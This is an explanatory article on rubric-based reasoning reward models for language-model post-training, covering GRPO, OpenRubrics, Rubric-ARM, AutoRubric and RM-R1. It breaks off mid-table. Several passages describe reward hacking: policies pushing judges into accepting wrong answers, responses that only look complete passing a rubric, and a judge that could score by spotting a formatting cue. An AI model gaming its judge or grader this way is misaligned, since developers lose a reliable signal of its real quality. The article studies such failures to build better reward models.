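# Reward models that reason through rubrics, and how deeply they must reason compared with the policy they judge

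## Reward models, rubrics and the meanings of depth

A reward model evaluates a language model's response to a prompt, usually by giving it a single number, and developers use the result to train the model that wrote the response. The model being trained is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, where a system improves by trying things and collecting rewards. Most reward models are now language models too. A rubric-based reasoning reward model starts from a list of criteria (the rubric), writes out how well the response meets them, and then gives its score.

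Such models exist because many answers can't easily be checked automatically. Wolfe, in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, starts with the easy case, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a fixed rule checks whether the code passes its tests or the final number matches. No such rule can score a short story or a piece of medical advice, so the reward has to come from a model's judgement. But writing several paragraphs before every score takes a lot of compute. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, set aside four GPU nodes to host their reasoning reward models, as many as they used to train the policy. This is a reason to ask how much of that reasoning the training needs, and whether the amount depends on how capable the policy is.

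### How a score changes the policy

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, put this in the vocabulary of reinforcement learning: the state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the action is the next token. In the simplest arrangement the reward arrives only when the response is complete, and training tries to maximise its expected value,

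$$J(\pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,[R(x, y)],$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the whole response, $R$ the reward and $\pi_\theta$ the policy with its adjustable weights $\theta$. In practice the training makes the tokens of high-scoring responses more likely and those of low-scoring responses less likely. The number carries no information about which sentence earned it. Nor does anything else cross over: whatever the reward model wrote on the way to its score stays behind, and a careful critique has exactly the same effect on the policy as a lucky guess that ends in the same number.

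The classic source of that number is the scalar reward model, which outputs one number from a single pass over the text and writes nothing. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes the standard recipe. The team took a language model, removed the final layer that turns its internal state into words, and trained it to put out a number instead. Paid labellers ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, and every pair within a ranking became a training comparison. The link between scores and preferences is the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons:

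$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

Here $y_w$ is the response the labeller preferred, $y_l$ is the other one, and $r$ is the score. If two responses have equal scores, a labeller is equally likely to prefer either. With a lead of one point, a labeller would prefer the higher-scoring response about 73% of the time, and with a lead of two points, about 88%. Training minimises the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l))$ over the comparisons. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so a score of 3.2 means nothing on its own, and the InstructGPT team added a constant to make the average score of human-written demonstrations zero.

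Much of the later work trains the policy with group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The policy writes a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt, the reward model scores each of them, and each response receives an advantage, which is its score relative to the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

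Every token in response $i$ gets the same $A_i$. A positive value raises the probability of those tokens and a negative one lowers it, with a limit on how much a single update can reward a change. For example, four responses with scores of 9, 6, 6 and 3 have a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of about 2.1, so their advantages are roughly +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4.

Now suppose the scores had been 6.1, 6.0, 6.0 and 5.9. The advantages would be the same. GRPO turns a difference of a tenth of a point into a full-sized training signal, which is fine unless the difference is noise rather than real quality. A uniformly generous reward model does no harm, since adding two points to every score does not change the advantages. If all the scores in a group are equal, the policy gets no signal from that prompt (implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero). According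 to *OR Else* (2026), a GRPO variant named Dr. GRPO corrects a bias in the optimisation that can favour longer responses, and a better reward model would not remove that bias.

*Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes online direct preference optimisation (online DPO). The current policy writes two responses and a second language model picks the better one, so no score is needed. Training with the loss function from *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) then raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with both probabilities measured against a frozen copy of the starting model.

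### One wrong answer, three reward models

The alternative to a scalar reward model is a judge, a reward model that generates its verdict as text. An answer-only judge outputs the verdict immediately, while a reasoning judge writes out a chain of reasoning first. Many papers call scalar reward models "discriminative" and both kinds of judge "generative". An example from *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) shows the difference.

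In one math problem, Tim cancels a $60 cable package and replaces it with Netflix for $10 a month and a bundle of Hulu and Disney Plus, which cost $10 each before a 20% bundle discount. The bundle costs $16, so he pays $26 and saves $34. A language model's solution reads well, but it takes $10 as the price of both bundled services together, so it prices the bundle at $8 and gets savings of $42.

The scalar reward model gave this solution 0.999 out of 1. It was trained on solutions labelled correct or incorrect, whereas the InstructGPT reward model was trained on ranked pairs, but both output a single score. An answer-only judge would be given the problem, the solution and the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", and its score would be the probability it assigns to the token "Yes". Although its verdict is a word, it would still have to do all the computation behind that verdict before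 producing its first token. The reasoning judge went through the solution line by line, recomputed the price of the bundle, marked that step as incorrect and ended on "No", giving the solution a score of 0.0015.

That score is an average over several chains of reasoning about the same solution. Zhang and colleagues sampled 32 chains by default and averaged the probability of "Yes" across them, so an error in one chain had little effect. Averaging repeated runs doesn't help a scalar model, because it returns the same number each time. Still, the researchers chose which examples to print, and the reasoning judge did less well in their second. For a wrong solution to a harder algebra problem, the scalar model's score was 0.827 and the reasoning judge's was 0.438. The printed chain found the error, but the average was only slightly below one half, the threshold for judging the solution wrong.

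None of these verdicts used a rubric. A rubric is a list of criteria, often weighted, for judging responses to a prompt or to a class of prompts. If the judge marks each criterion as met ($c_k = 1$) or unmet ($c_k = 0$) and criterion $k$ has weight $w_k$, a simple reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k c_k}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

Suppose the rubric for Tim's bill gives three points for applying the discount to both services, two for subtracting the new total from $60 and one for stating the result in dollars. The faulty solution fails only the first criterion, so it gets 3 of 6 points, or 0.5. That may be too generous for a wrong answer, and whoever sets the weights has to decide. A weighted rubric is unnecessary for arithmetic. It makes more sense for a question like whether someone with chest pain can wait until morning, where a response may be right about the urgency but leave out what to do in the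 meantime.

Rubrics and reasoning are separate features of a judge. An answer-only judge can have a rubric in its prompt and still output only a score, and a reasoning judge can reason at length without a list of criteria. Liu and colleagues included an answer-only judge with a rubric in their experiments to see whether a good rubric could replace reasoning.

### Scoring one response or comparing two

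In pointwise scoring, the judge sees one response and scores it. Liu and colleagues used whole numbers from 0 to 9. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Online DPO needs only to know which response is better, but GRPO needs a number for every response. Getting those numbers for a group of eight takes eight pointwise judgements, or 28 if the judge compares every pair. Liu and colleagues mainly used pointwise scoring because it takes fewer judgements.

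The two formats also have different biases. Pairwise judges tend to favour the response in a particular position, often the first. Guo and colleagues addressed this by running each comparison in both orders and averaging the results, which doubles the computation again. Pointwise judges tend to bunch their marks, for example by giving nearly everything a 3 out of 5, and Wolfe lists this among the known biases of language models as judges. Bunching is a problem for GRPO, which gets no training signal when the scores tie. A partial remedy is to use the probability the judge assigns to each possible mark, rather than only the mark it prints. Liu and colleagues averaged the marks from 0 to 9, weighted by these probabilities, and used the result as the reward. Two responses that would both have received a 6 could then score, for example, 5.8 and 6.3.

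### From scalar scores to rubrics

Scalar models trained on human preferences were the standard around 2022. Prompting an off-the-shelf language model to act as a judge became popular after GPT-4's release in 2023, first as a cheap way to evaluate chatbots. This method needed no training data, but on reasoning problems the untrained judges usually did worse than reward models trained for the job, as Zhang and colleagues also found.

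The 2024 work on generative verifiers introduced a way to train the judge while keeping its ability to write. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, using a 9-billion-parameter reasoning judge to pick the best of several candidate solutions raised the share of problems solved from 73% to 93.4%. The judge only selected among finished solutions. Nobody trained a policy against its scores, which is a harder test because a policy in training keeps producing new kinds of response and moves towards whatever scores well. Critique-writing reward models, which write an assessment of the response and derive the reward from it, date from the same period. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) groups them with generative verifiers.

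In 2025 researchers began to treat judging as a reasoning task and used reinforcement learning to train judges for it, including RM-R1 and DeepSeek-GRM. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025), by contrast, trained judges without step-by-step rationales and used their confidence in the verdict as the reward, as with an answer-only judge.

Rubrics have no clear inventor. Wolfe describes how prompts for judges gradually grew more specific until they became checklists. Constitutional AI, which guides a model's training with a list of written principles, was an early related method. HealthBench, a medical benchmark, has physicians write a separate rubric for each conversation. Both give a model criteria for judging responses, but HealthBench does so only to evaluate finished models. The 2025 paper *Rubrics as Rewards* turned prompt-specific checklists like these into a training reward.

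### What "depth" can mean

When someone asks how deeply a judge must reason compared with its policy, the question can be about three quite different things.

The most literal meaning of depth is the number of reasoning tokens, or how much step-by-step text the judge writes before its verdict. Liu and colleagues call this reasoning effort. The questions are whether a judge that writes more gives a better training signal, and whether it has to write as much as the policy does. In their experiments, though, the judges were deeper than the policies by this measure from the start, because the policies were models that answer directly, with no separate reasoning. The policies could write at most 2,048 tokens, while the judges could generate up to 4,096.

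Depth can also mean how capable the judge is, both on its own and compared with the policy. Researchers usually approximate capability by parameter count, the number of adjustable weights in a model, and they have long used judges both smaller and larger than the policy. The InstructGPT paper used a reward model of 6 billion parameters for policies of up to 175 billion, because this saved computation and the larger reward models were unstable in training. Guo and colleagues instead used a large version of Google's PaLM 2 to judge an extra-small one.

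Parameter count is a rough measure of ability. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, paired a policy of 1.5 billion parameters with a newer judge of 0.6 billion and found that they solved almost the same share of test problems, 61% and 58.5%. Wang therefore also measures the capability gap by performance:

$$\text{gap} = \mathrm{logit}(\text{judge's AUC}) - \mathrm{logit}(\text{policy's accuracy}).$$

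The AUC is the probability that the judge scores a randomly chosen correct solution above a randomly chosen wrong one, and the logit turns a probability into log odds. A judge with an AUC of 0.844 has a gap of 2.40 over a policy that solves 33% of the problems. A better judge, with an AUC of 0.873, has a smaller gap of 1.49 over a stronger policy that solves 61%.

This is the crux of the capability question. On what Wang terms the gap account, the lead is what protects against reward hacking, in which the score from the training judge rises while quality by an independent standard stalls or falls. On the judge account, the judge's own quality does the protecting, whatever the policy can do. The practical difference is large. If the lead matters, every improvement in the policy calls for a new judge; if only quality matters, a good judge stays good for longer. Even then it may not last for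 ever: *DeepSeekMath* warned that an old reward model may no longer be sufficient once the policy has moved on, and tried retraining it on the policy's fresh output. (Wang also writes of the "depth" of judge hacking, meaning how far the policy has pushed the judge into accepting wrong answers. That is a measure of damage and has nothing to do with how the judge works.)

Token counts and capability are hard to separate in practice. Liu and colleagues find in their survey that a judge's accuracy tracks the reasoning ability of its underlying language model, especially in mathematics and coding, so a judge that writes long chains of reasoning may succeed because of the chains or because of the model that writes them. Experiments can hold one of the two constant. Wang's judges all answered "Yes" or "No" immediately, so their results are evidence about capability but not about the value of longer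 reasoning.

Depth can also mean the number of layers in a network, as it does in "deep learning". Writing out its reasoning gives a shallow network more steps of computation. A scalar model has to reach its score in one pass through its layers, while a reasoning judge makes another pass for each token it writes and can build on what it has already written. But the experiments on judges compare whole models of different sizes, and a bigger model can have wider layers as well as more of them. The evidence is mostly about reasoning tokens and capability, and it gives no good reason to require a judge to have as many layers as the policy it judges.

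## Writing or generating the rubric

Experts can write a rubric by hand, or a strong language model can write one for each prompt. Developers can also train a smaller model to write rubrics, or let the judge come up with criteria as it evaluates. More reasoning doesn't make up for a bad rubric, because a judge that applies it carefully will still reward bad responses.

### Four sources and what they cost

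Researchers usually treat expert rubrics as the standard. In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) note that datasets with expert rubrics, like the ones physicians wrote for HealthBench, can require hundreds of physicians or bankers. Experts also make mistakes. Tkachenko and colleagues left out the chemistry section of one expert dataset because its criteria were vague or hedged and inconsistent about how precise a number had to be. They also found that HealthBench's expert-written example responses don't score highly under HealthBench's own rubrics, so a rubric may require more than a good practitioner would write.

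Prompting a strong model to write the rubric replaces human work with a few model calls per prompt, and *Rubrics as Rewards* got its checklists this way. But model-written rubrics can miss much of what people would include. *RubricBench* (2026) compared the two and found that the best method recovered only 53.8% of the human criteria, even though it started from high-level criteria that people had chosen. In one programming example, the request wasn't feasible, and the human rubric required the response to say so. The model's rubric instead checked for routine implementation details, such as specific libraries. It passed a response that only looked complete and failed an honest one with working code.

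According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), replacing generated rubrics with human ones on RubricBench's 1,147 comparisons improved judges' accuracy by 27% on average. Those comparisons are deliberately hard, so the gap on everyday prompts is probably smaller. The survey also claims that using more computation to write the rubric can't close the gap. Rubricon, which came out a few months later, is some evidence against that. It drafts five rubrics per prompt, tries them on sample responses from a strong and a weak model, keeps the draft that best separates the two, and then adds and removes criteria. Tkachenko and colleagues ranked eight responses per task by the generated rubric and again by the expert one. The average correlation between the two rankings rose from 0.36 for a first draft to 0.43 after two rounds of revision, still far below 1, which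 would mean identical rankings.

A trained rubric generator takes more work at the start, because it needs thousands of examples and a training run. Afterwards, a small model can write rubrics with little compute. But the examples are mostly pairs of responses with the better one labeled, so the generator can learn what tends to separate the two without learning what the task requires.

The last option is a judge that writes its own criteria, as RM-R1 does. This needs no second model, but the judge uses tokens to write criteria at every judgement. It may also apply different criteria to different responses, which makes their scores hard to compare within a GRPO group. A judge that has already read both responses can also choose criteria that favor the one it prefers.

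### OpenRubrics: criteria from preferences

The best-documented trained rubric generator is from *OpenRubrics* by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025). They give a language model a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected response, and ask it for criteria that explain the preference. In their example, the prompt is to rewrite "I was delighted to hear from you" in the negative. The preferred response is "I was not delighted to hear from you" and the rejected one is "I did not hear from you."

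The model sorts its criteria into hard rules, which the prompt states outright, and principles, which are qualities a good response should have that the prompt doesn't request. Here the hard rule is to make the sentence negative. The principles are to preserve the meaning and intent while negating it, and to keep the grammatical structure. Both responses are negative sentences, so both arguably pass the hard rule, and only the principles distinguish them. A model that saw only the prompt could easily have left out the principles, which is the reason for showing it contrasting responses.

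Next comes a filter. The same language model reads the rubric and the two responses, without the label, and says which response is better. If it disagrees with the label, the team drops the rubric. For prompts with a longer ranking of responses, the model judges every pair, and the rubric survives if

$$\mathrm{Acc} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(a,b)\in P} \mathbb{1}\big[\hat{\ell}_{ab} = \ell_{ab}\big] \ge 0.5,$$

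where $P$ is the set of pairs, $\ell_{ab}$ is the known preference and $\hat{\ell}_{ab}$ is the model's verdict. From a surviving rubric, the team keeps only the pairs that the model judged correctly. *CDRRM* (2026), a later method, uses the same kind of filter.

This catches rubrics that favor the wrong response. It is less good at catching useless ones, because a capable model can often pick the better response without a rubric, and the filter doesn't check whether it would have. Some of the labels also come from models instead of people. For the science and medical prompts, OpenRubrics collected answers from several language models and used two existing reward models to pick the best and worst. Some of the rubrics therefore describe the preferences of older reward models.

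The team then fine-tuned two copies of Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, which together form Rubric-RM. One learned to write the rubric from the prompt alone, so the same rubric can serve for every response to that prompt. The other learned to pick the better response given the rubric.

Across ten test categories, Rubric-RM averaged 70.1% accuracy, against 61.7% for the best existing judge of similar size. The paper reports this difference of 8.4 percentage points as an "8.4%" improvement. The same Qwen model without the fine-tuning scored 57.7% when prompted to write a rubric and then judge, so prompting a small model to write a rubric is not enough.

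Rubrics don't help everywhere, either. The team also tried two commercial models: GPT-4.1 mini wrote the rubrics and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite judged. Rubrics raised the average from 64.9% to 71.3%. Accuracy rose from 13.2% to 42.5% on a benchmark of precise instructions, but fell from 89.6% to 79.6% in the plain chat category of RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. A checklist is good for catching a broken word limit, but for a casual question it may draw the judge's attention to things that hardly matter.

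Rubrics can also shorten a reward model's reasoning. In timings from a later version of the paper, Rubric-RM took 131 seconds for 100 samples, while the two 7-billion-parameter versions of RM-R1 took 171 and 260 seconds. Rubric-RM writes a short rubric and then a short judgement, while RM-R1 writes a long chain of reasoning.

### Training the generator and the judge in turn

The OpenRubrics generator learns by imitating rubrics that passed the filter, but it gets no feedback on whether a judge using its own rubric got the right answer. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds that feedback with a method called Rubric-ARM. The generator and the judge first learn by imitation, as before, and then reinforcement learning improves them alternately.

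In the judge's training phase, the generator stays frozen. It writes one rubric per example, and the judge trains on that rubric repeatedly. The judge receives one reward for the right verdict and another for following the format, which includes addressing every criterion with an explanation. In the generator's training phase, the judge stays frozen. The generator writes several rubrics for each prompt, and the judge reaches one verdict with each rubric. A rubric receives a reward of 1 if the verdict matches the known preference and 0 otherwise. Both phases use GRPO to update the model being trained.

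The judge goes first because a bad judge is a bad teacher for the generator. Suppose it reaches the right verdict only 60% of the time even with a sound rubric. Then four sound rubrics in ten earn nothing, and training pushes the generator away from them. Xu and colleagues express this as the variance of the training updates. If $p$ is the probability of a correct verdict with a given rubric, and $u_j$ and $u_r$ are the directions in which an update would make the judge's verdict or the generator's rubric more likely, then

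$$\mathrm{Var}_{\text{judge}} = p(1-p)\,\lVert u_j\rVert^2, \qquad \mathrm{Var}_{\text{generator}} = \mathbb{E}\big[p(1-p)\,\lVert u_r\rVert^2\big] + \mathrm{Var}_r(p\,u_r).$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is the noise in the verdict. It falls from 0.24 when the judge is right 60% of the time to 0.09 when it is right 90% of the time, so a more accurate judge gives the generator a less noisy signal. The last term appears only for the generator, because each new rubric changes the odds of a correct verdict, whereas the judge is trained on a fixed rubric. The proof that the generator's updates are noisier also needs an assumption about the relative sizes of $u_r$ and $u_j$. The paper justifies this assumption partly on the grounds that the two models write texts of similar length.

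The experimental support for this order is weaker than it first looks. Training the generator first lowered average accuracy from 74.8% to 72.4%, but about 70% of that drop comes from the precise-instruction test in RewardBench 2, where accuracy fell from 41.9% to 24.4%. Without that test, the difference is about 0.8 points. Results on the test are also erratic. The untrained Qwen baseline scored 8.1% on it in the OpenRubrics paper and 21.9% in this one.

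Rubric-ARM's overall gain is more convincing. It scored 74.8% to Rubric-RM's 70.1%, and it improved on nearly all the benchmarks. On a test of creative writing preferences, which neither judge had trained on, Rubric-ARM scored 63.2% and Rubric-RM 60.3%. Xu and colleagues also used Rubric-ARM as the judge to train a 7-billion-parameter policy with GRPO. The policy's average score on instruction-following and chat benchmarks rose from 46.8 to 55.4, while the same training with RM-R1 as the judge reached 52.3.

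Rewarding correct verdicts does not remove the weakness of learning from pairs. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) trains its generator on a similar reward and treats telling two responses apart and being faithful to the task as separate targets. Tkachenko and colleagues report results that seem to show the difference, although they tested the OpenRubrics generator, not Rubric-ARM's. The OpenRubrics generator predicted human preferences almost as well as Rubricon (57.5% against 59.8%), but on HealthBench its rankings had a correlation of only 0.12 with those from the physicians' rubrics, against 0.39 for Rubricon.

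The comparison favors Rubricon, though, because it used the much stronger GPT-5.1 and had sample responses, including an expert's, while the OpenRubrics generator is a small model that worked from the prompt alone. The model that checked the criteria didn't have the prompt, so it could not have checked whether a response preserves the meaning of the original sentence. This also puts rubrics in the OpenRubrics style at a disadvantage.

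*C2* (2026) adds a safeguard at judging time. The judge first labels the rubric as helpful or misleading, and ignores it if it looks misleading.

### Steps that correct solutions share

When a problem has a known answer, the rubric can come from the policy's own work. *AutoRubric* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this for problems that combine text and images, such as geometry questions with a diagram, in order to reward sound reasoning as well as the right final answer. In one example, a folding door 8.0 units wide consists of rhombuses 0.4 units across, so there are 20 of them. One solution divides correctly to get 20, halves it for no good reason, adds 1 to reach 11, and then gives 20 as the answer. A check of only the final answer gives this solution full marks.

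To build a rubric, the researchers have a lightly trained version of the model attempt each problem eight times and throw away the attempts with wrong answers. If more than three remain, a larger text-only model, gpt-oss-120b, compares them and lists the steps they have in common. A step that keeps turning up in correct solutions is probably necessary, and one that appears once may be a detour or a mistake. The resulting rubrics average about 3.5 criteria, all with equal weight. During training a judge finds the fraction of these steps that a solution contains, and this fraction is mixed with the reward for the correct answer:

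$$r = \lambda\, r_{\text{answer}} + (1-\lambda)\, r_{\text{rubric}}.$$

The judge doesn't need to see the image, because the rubric already lists what to look for.

Jia and colleagues measured strict accuracy, which counts a correct answer only if the written reasoning leads to it. Training on answers alone gave 47.1%, adding a judge without a rubric gave 49.4%, and adding the rubric gave 53.2%. The judge without a rubric lowered ordinary accuracy from 53.8% to 53.1%, while the judge with the rubric raised it to 55.3%. Judging made each training step about 40% longer.

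The method produced rubrics for only 67% of the training problems. The remaining problems include ones the model could rarely solve, where guidance would be most useful. The method also doesn't work for essays, which have no correct answer to filter by. A valid but unusual solution will lose points for skipping the common steps.

### Turning criterion scores into a reward

AutoRubric's equal weights are the simplest way to combine criteria. The weighted reward introduced earlier counts each criterion as met or unmet, but the judge can also give partial scores. If response $y$ gets a score $s_k$ between 0 and 1 on criterion $k$, the reward is

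$$R(y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, s_k(y)}{\sum_k \max(w_k, 0)}.$$

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the sum without the denominator, which makes no difference if the weights add up to 1. Tkachenko and colleagues divide by the sum of the positive weights only, so that a rubric can include penalties. For example, a dangerous recommendation with a weight of −20 lowers the score without changing the maximum.

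Suppose two responses answer someone with chest pain, and a judge gives them these invented scores:

| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the urgency clear | 40 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Explains what to do in the meantime | 30 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Gives reasons for the advice | 20 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Uses plain language | 10 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| **Weighted total** | | **0.73** | **0.76** |
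| **Total with equal weights** | | **0.80** | **0.75** |

Response A's weighted total is 0.16 + 0.30 + 0.18 + 0.09 = 0.73, and B's is 0.36 + 0.18 + 0.14 + 0.08 = 0.76. B wins because it scores higher on urgency, the most important criterion, though A would win with equal weights because it scores higher on the other three. If those three weights keep their proportions, A wins when urgency counts for less than about 36% of the total.

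Because GRPO rescales the scores, even a gap of 0.03 matters. If A and B were the whole group, the winner would get an advantage of +1 and the loser −1 under either set of weights. The weights determine which response the policy learns to imitate, even though the judge's scores are identical in both cases.

Nobody has a very principled way to choose the weights of a rubric's criteria. Rubricon has a model label each criterion as critical, major or minor, worth 5, 3 and 1 points. Weighting all criteria equally avoids the decision, but *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) shows cases where several small points of style together outweigh factual correctness.

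### How rubrics go wrong

Equal weighting also makes overlap between criteria a bigger problem. If a rubric has separate criteria for treating chest pain as urgent, recommending emergency care and telling the person to call an ambulance, one sentence can earn credit three times. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) filters out redundant criteria, then weights the rest to correct for correlations among them.

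Vague criteria, such as "The answer is coherent", cause problems because the judge may read them differently each time. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) suggests splitting this example into narrower questions, such as whether there is a premise, whether something supports it, and whether the ending is consistent with what came before. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) has a model rate every criterion on whether it can be answered yes or no from the response alone, whether different judges would read it the same way, and whether it contains exactly one requirement.

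Missing criteria are harder to find because, as *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) notes, the remaining criteria still look sound when examined one by one. Rubricon searches for gaps in several ways. Checking the rubric against everything the prompt explicitly asked for did not change its average agreement with experts. Generating deliberately bad responses and turning their overlooked defects into criteria raised the correlation with experts from 0.362 to 0.388. Apparently the gaps were mostly failures that the prompt had no reason to mention, and a policy in training can find them too.

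Criteria that every response passes add the same amount to every score, so they contribute nothing to training under GRPO. When all the responses actually meet all the criteria, the only score differences left for the policy to learn from are the judge's random errors.

A rubric can stop distinguishing between responses during training, as the policy learns to satisfy it. *Rethinking Rubric Generation* splits any criterion that more than two sample responses satisfy into finer ones. In *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (Sheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026), the policy keeps writing new criteria for its own reasoning on problems with known answers. A criterion counts only if some attempts pass it and others fail, and if passing it correlates above 0.2 with getting the answer right. The policy also earns a reward for the share of its criteria that qualify.

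Pruning also risks removing criteria that may matter later. If every response now tells the person with chest pain to get help, that criterion doesn't help rank them, but without it, a later version of the policy could leave out the advice and score just as well.

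## Training the judge to reason before it scores

A judge also has to learn how to use a rubric. In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that language models prompted to judge tend to reason superficially, so their reasoning does little to improve the verdict. They therefore train the judge much as developers train models to solve math problems. The judge first imitates good examples of reasoning, then practices on comparisons with a known answer. The resulting judges have 7, 14 or 32 billion parameters.

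### Rubrics for chat, solutions for math

RM-R1 is a pairwise judge. Given a prompt and two responses, it first labels the prompt as "Chat" or "Reasoning". Reasoning covers math, code and anything that needs domain knowledge or several steps of inference, while Chat covers open conversation, rewriting, safety questions and general help.

For a chat prompt, the judge writes a rubric, gives each criterion a weight, explains its choices and compares the responses, quoting or summarizing them. For a reasoning prompt, it skips the rubric, solves the problem itself and checks both responses against its solution. A judge can't apply the criterion "the answer is correct" without knowing the answer. For Tim's cable bill, the judge gets $34 and compares each response's answer with that.

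The weights in these rubrics are only text. The judge ends by choosing A or B, and no formula multiplies the weights by criterion scores, so a criterion weighted at 40% may count for more or less than that.

The paper's example is the prompt "symptoms of sickle-cell disease". One response is a bare list of 11 symptoms, and the other explains the disease and describes seven. A judge trained by reinforcement learning alone weighted relevance at 40% and comprehensiveness and clarity at 30% each, and picked the bare list. RM-R1 put accuracy first, at 40%, and picked the other response because the list included symptoms it judged atypical, such as skin lesions and vision loss. RM-R1's rubric is clearly better for a medical question. But sickle-cell disease can damage the retina, and some patients lose sight, so RM-R1 was at least partly wrong to count vision loss as an error. Checking accuracy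 requires medical knowledge that a rubric can't supply.

### Learning from stronger judges

The first stage of training is distillation, in which the judge imitates stronger models. Chen and colleagues took just under 9,000 comparisons, about 12% of their training data, and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a judgement for each. About a quarter of the judgements reached the wrong verdict, mostly on the harder chat prompts. For those, the team gave OpenAI's o3 the failed judgement and the correct answer, and o3 wrote a new judgement that reached the correct verdict.

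The judge then learns to reproduce these texts token by token. If $q_\theta$ is the probability the judge assigns to a token, and $j^*$ is the stronger model's judgement of responses $y_a$ and $y_b$ to prompt $x$, training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,\,y_a,\,y_b,\,j^*)}\ \sum_{t} \log q_\theta\big(j^*_t \mid x, y_a, y_b, j^*_{<t}\big).$$

One worry is that o3 had the verdict before it wrote the reasons, so its text may defend a conclusion without showing how to reach it. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem in training DeepSeek-GRM. When the prompt included the right answer, the model sometimes cut its critique short, especially on reasoning tasks.

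### Practicing on known verdicts

In the second stage the judge writes its own judgements of about 64,000 comparisons, and a simple rule rewards the verdict:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{j\sim q_\theta}\big[R(j)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_\theta \,\Vert\, q_{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad R(j) = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if the verdict matches the label,}\\ -1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The second term lightly penalizes the judge ($\beta = 0.001$) for drifting from $q_{\text{ref}}$, a copy of the judge frozen before this stage. Chen and colleagues also tried rewarding the correct format, but this made no significant difference because the distilled judge already followed it.

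The updates use GRPO, with the judge now in the position of the policy. Suppose the judge writes eight judgements of one comparison and six of them pick the right response (RM-R1 actually samples seven). The rewards are six +1s and two −1s, so

$$\mathrm{mean} = \frac{6-2}{8} = 0.5, \qquad \mathrm{std} = \sqrt{1 - 0.5^2} \approx 0.87,$$

$$A_{\text{right}} = \frac{1-0.5}{0.87} \approx +0.58, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = \frac{-1-0.5}{0.87} \approx -1.73.$$

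Each wrong judgement counts three times as much as each right one, but the two groups have equal total weight, since $6 \times 0.58$ and $2 \times 1.73$ are both about 3.5. A reward of 0 instead of −1 for a wrong verdict would give exactly the same advantages. More generally, if a share $p$ of the judgements is right, the advantage is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ for each right judgement and $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$ for each wrong one. A single right judgement among eight would get +2.65.

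The update also reinforces the rubric, weights and quotations in a correct judgement, whether or not they contributed to the verdict. With only two responses to choose from, a coin toss is right half the time, so plenty of bad rubrics earn a reward. (*SciGen-Verifier*, a judge for scientific images, also gets a reward for the rubric items its reasoning mentions, as *SciGen-Verifier* (2026) describes.)

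Rewarding correct verdicts also rewards a judge for relying on any cue that predicts the label. Chen and colleagues found such a cue in their main source of preference data. In one portion, about 30% of the dataset, the rejected responses consistently contained a chat-formatting marker that the preferred ones lacked. A judge could have scored perfectly there by looking for the marker, so they left that portion out.

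The paper also gives a short proof that practice should add something to imitation. Suppose a judge could rely on a response's accuracy or on the length of its list, and these two cues usually agree. A distillation set keeps only successful judgements, so if the cues disagree more often in failed judgements, the filter removes many of the cases that would teach the judge which cue to trust. If half of all judgements succeed, and the cues disagree in 5% of the successes and 25% of the failures, they disagree 15% of the time overall but only 5% of the time in the distillation set. The proof is little more than this arithmetic, and its conclusion depends on the assumption that the cues disagree more often in failed judgements. In RM-R1's case, o3's corrections returned some of the hard cases to the set.

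The training curves of the 14-billion-parameter judge are perhaps better evidence for doing both stages. Without distillation, its judgements grew steadily longer, and its reward dropped sharply near the end of training. After distillation, its judgements first became shorter and then longer again, while its reward rose smoothly. Longer judgements don't necessarily mean deeper thought, though. RM-R1's version of GRPO divides each judgement's contribution by its length, so each token in a long wrong judgement gets a weaker penalty than each token in a short one. Dr. GRPO corrects this kind of length bias.

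### How much the rubric adds

Chen and colleagues added the ingredients one at a time to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model and tested each version on RewardBench:

| Version | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
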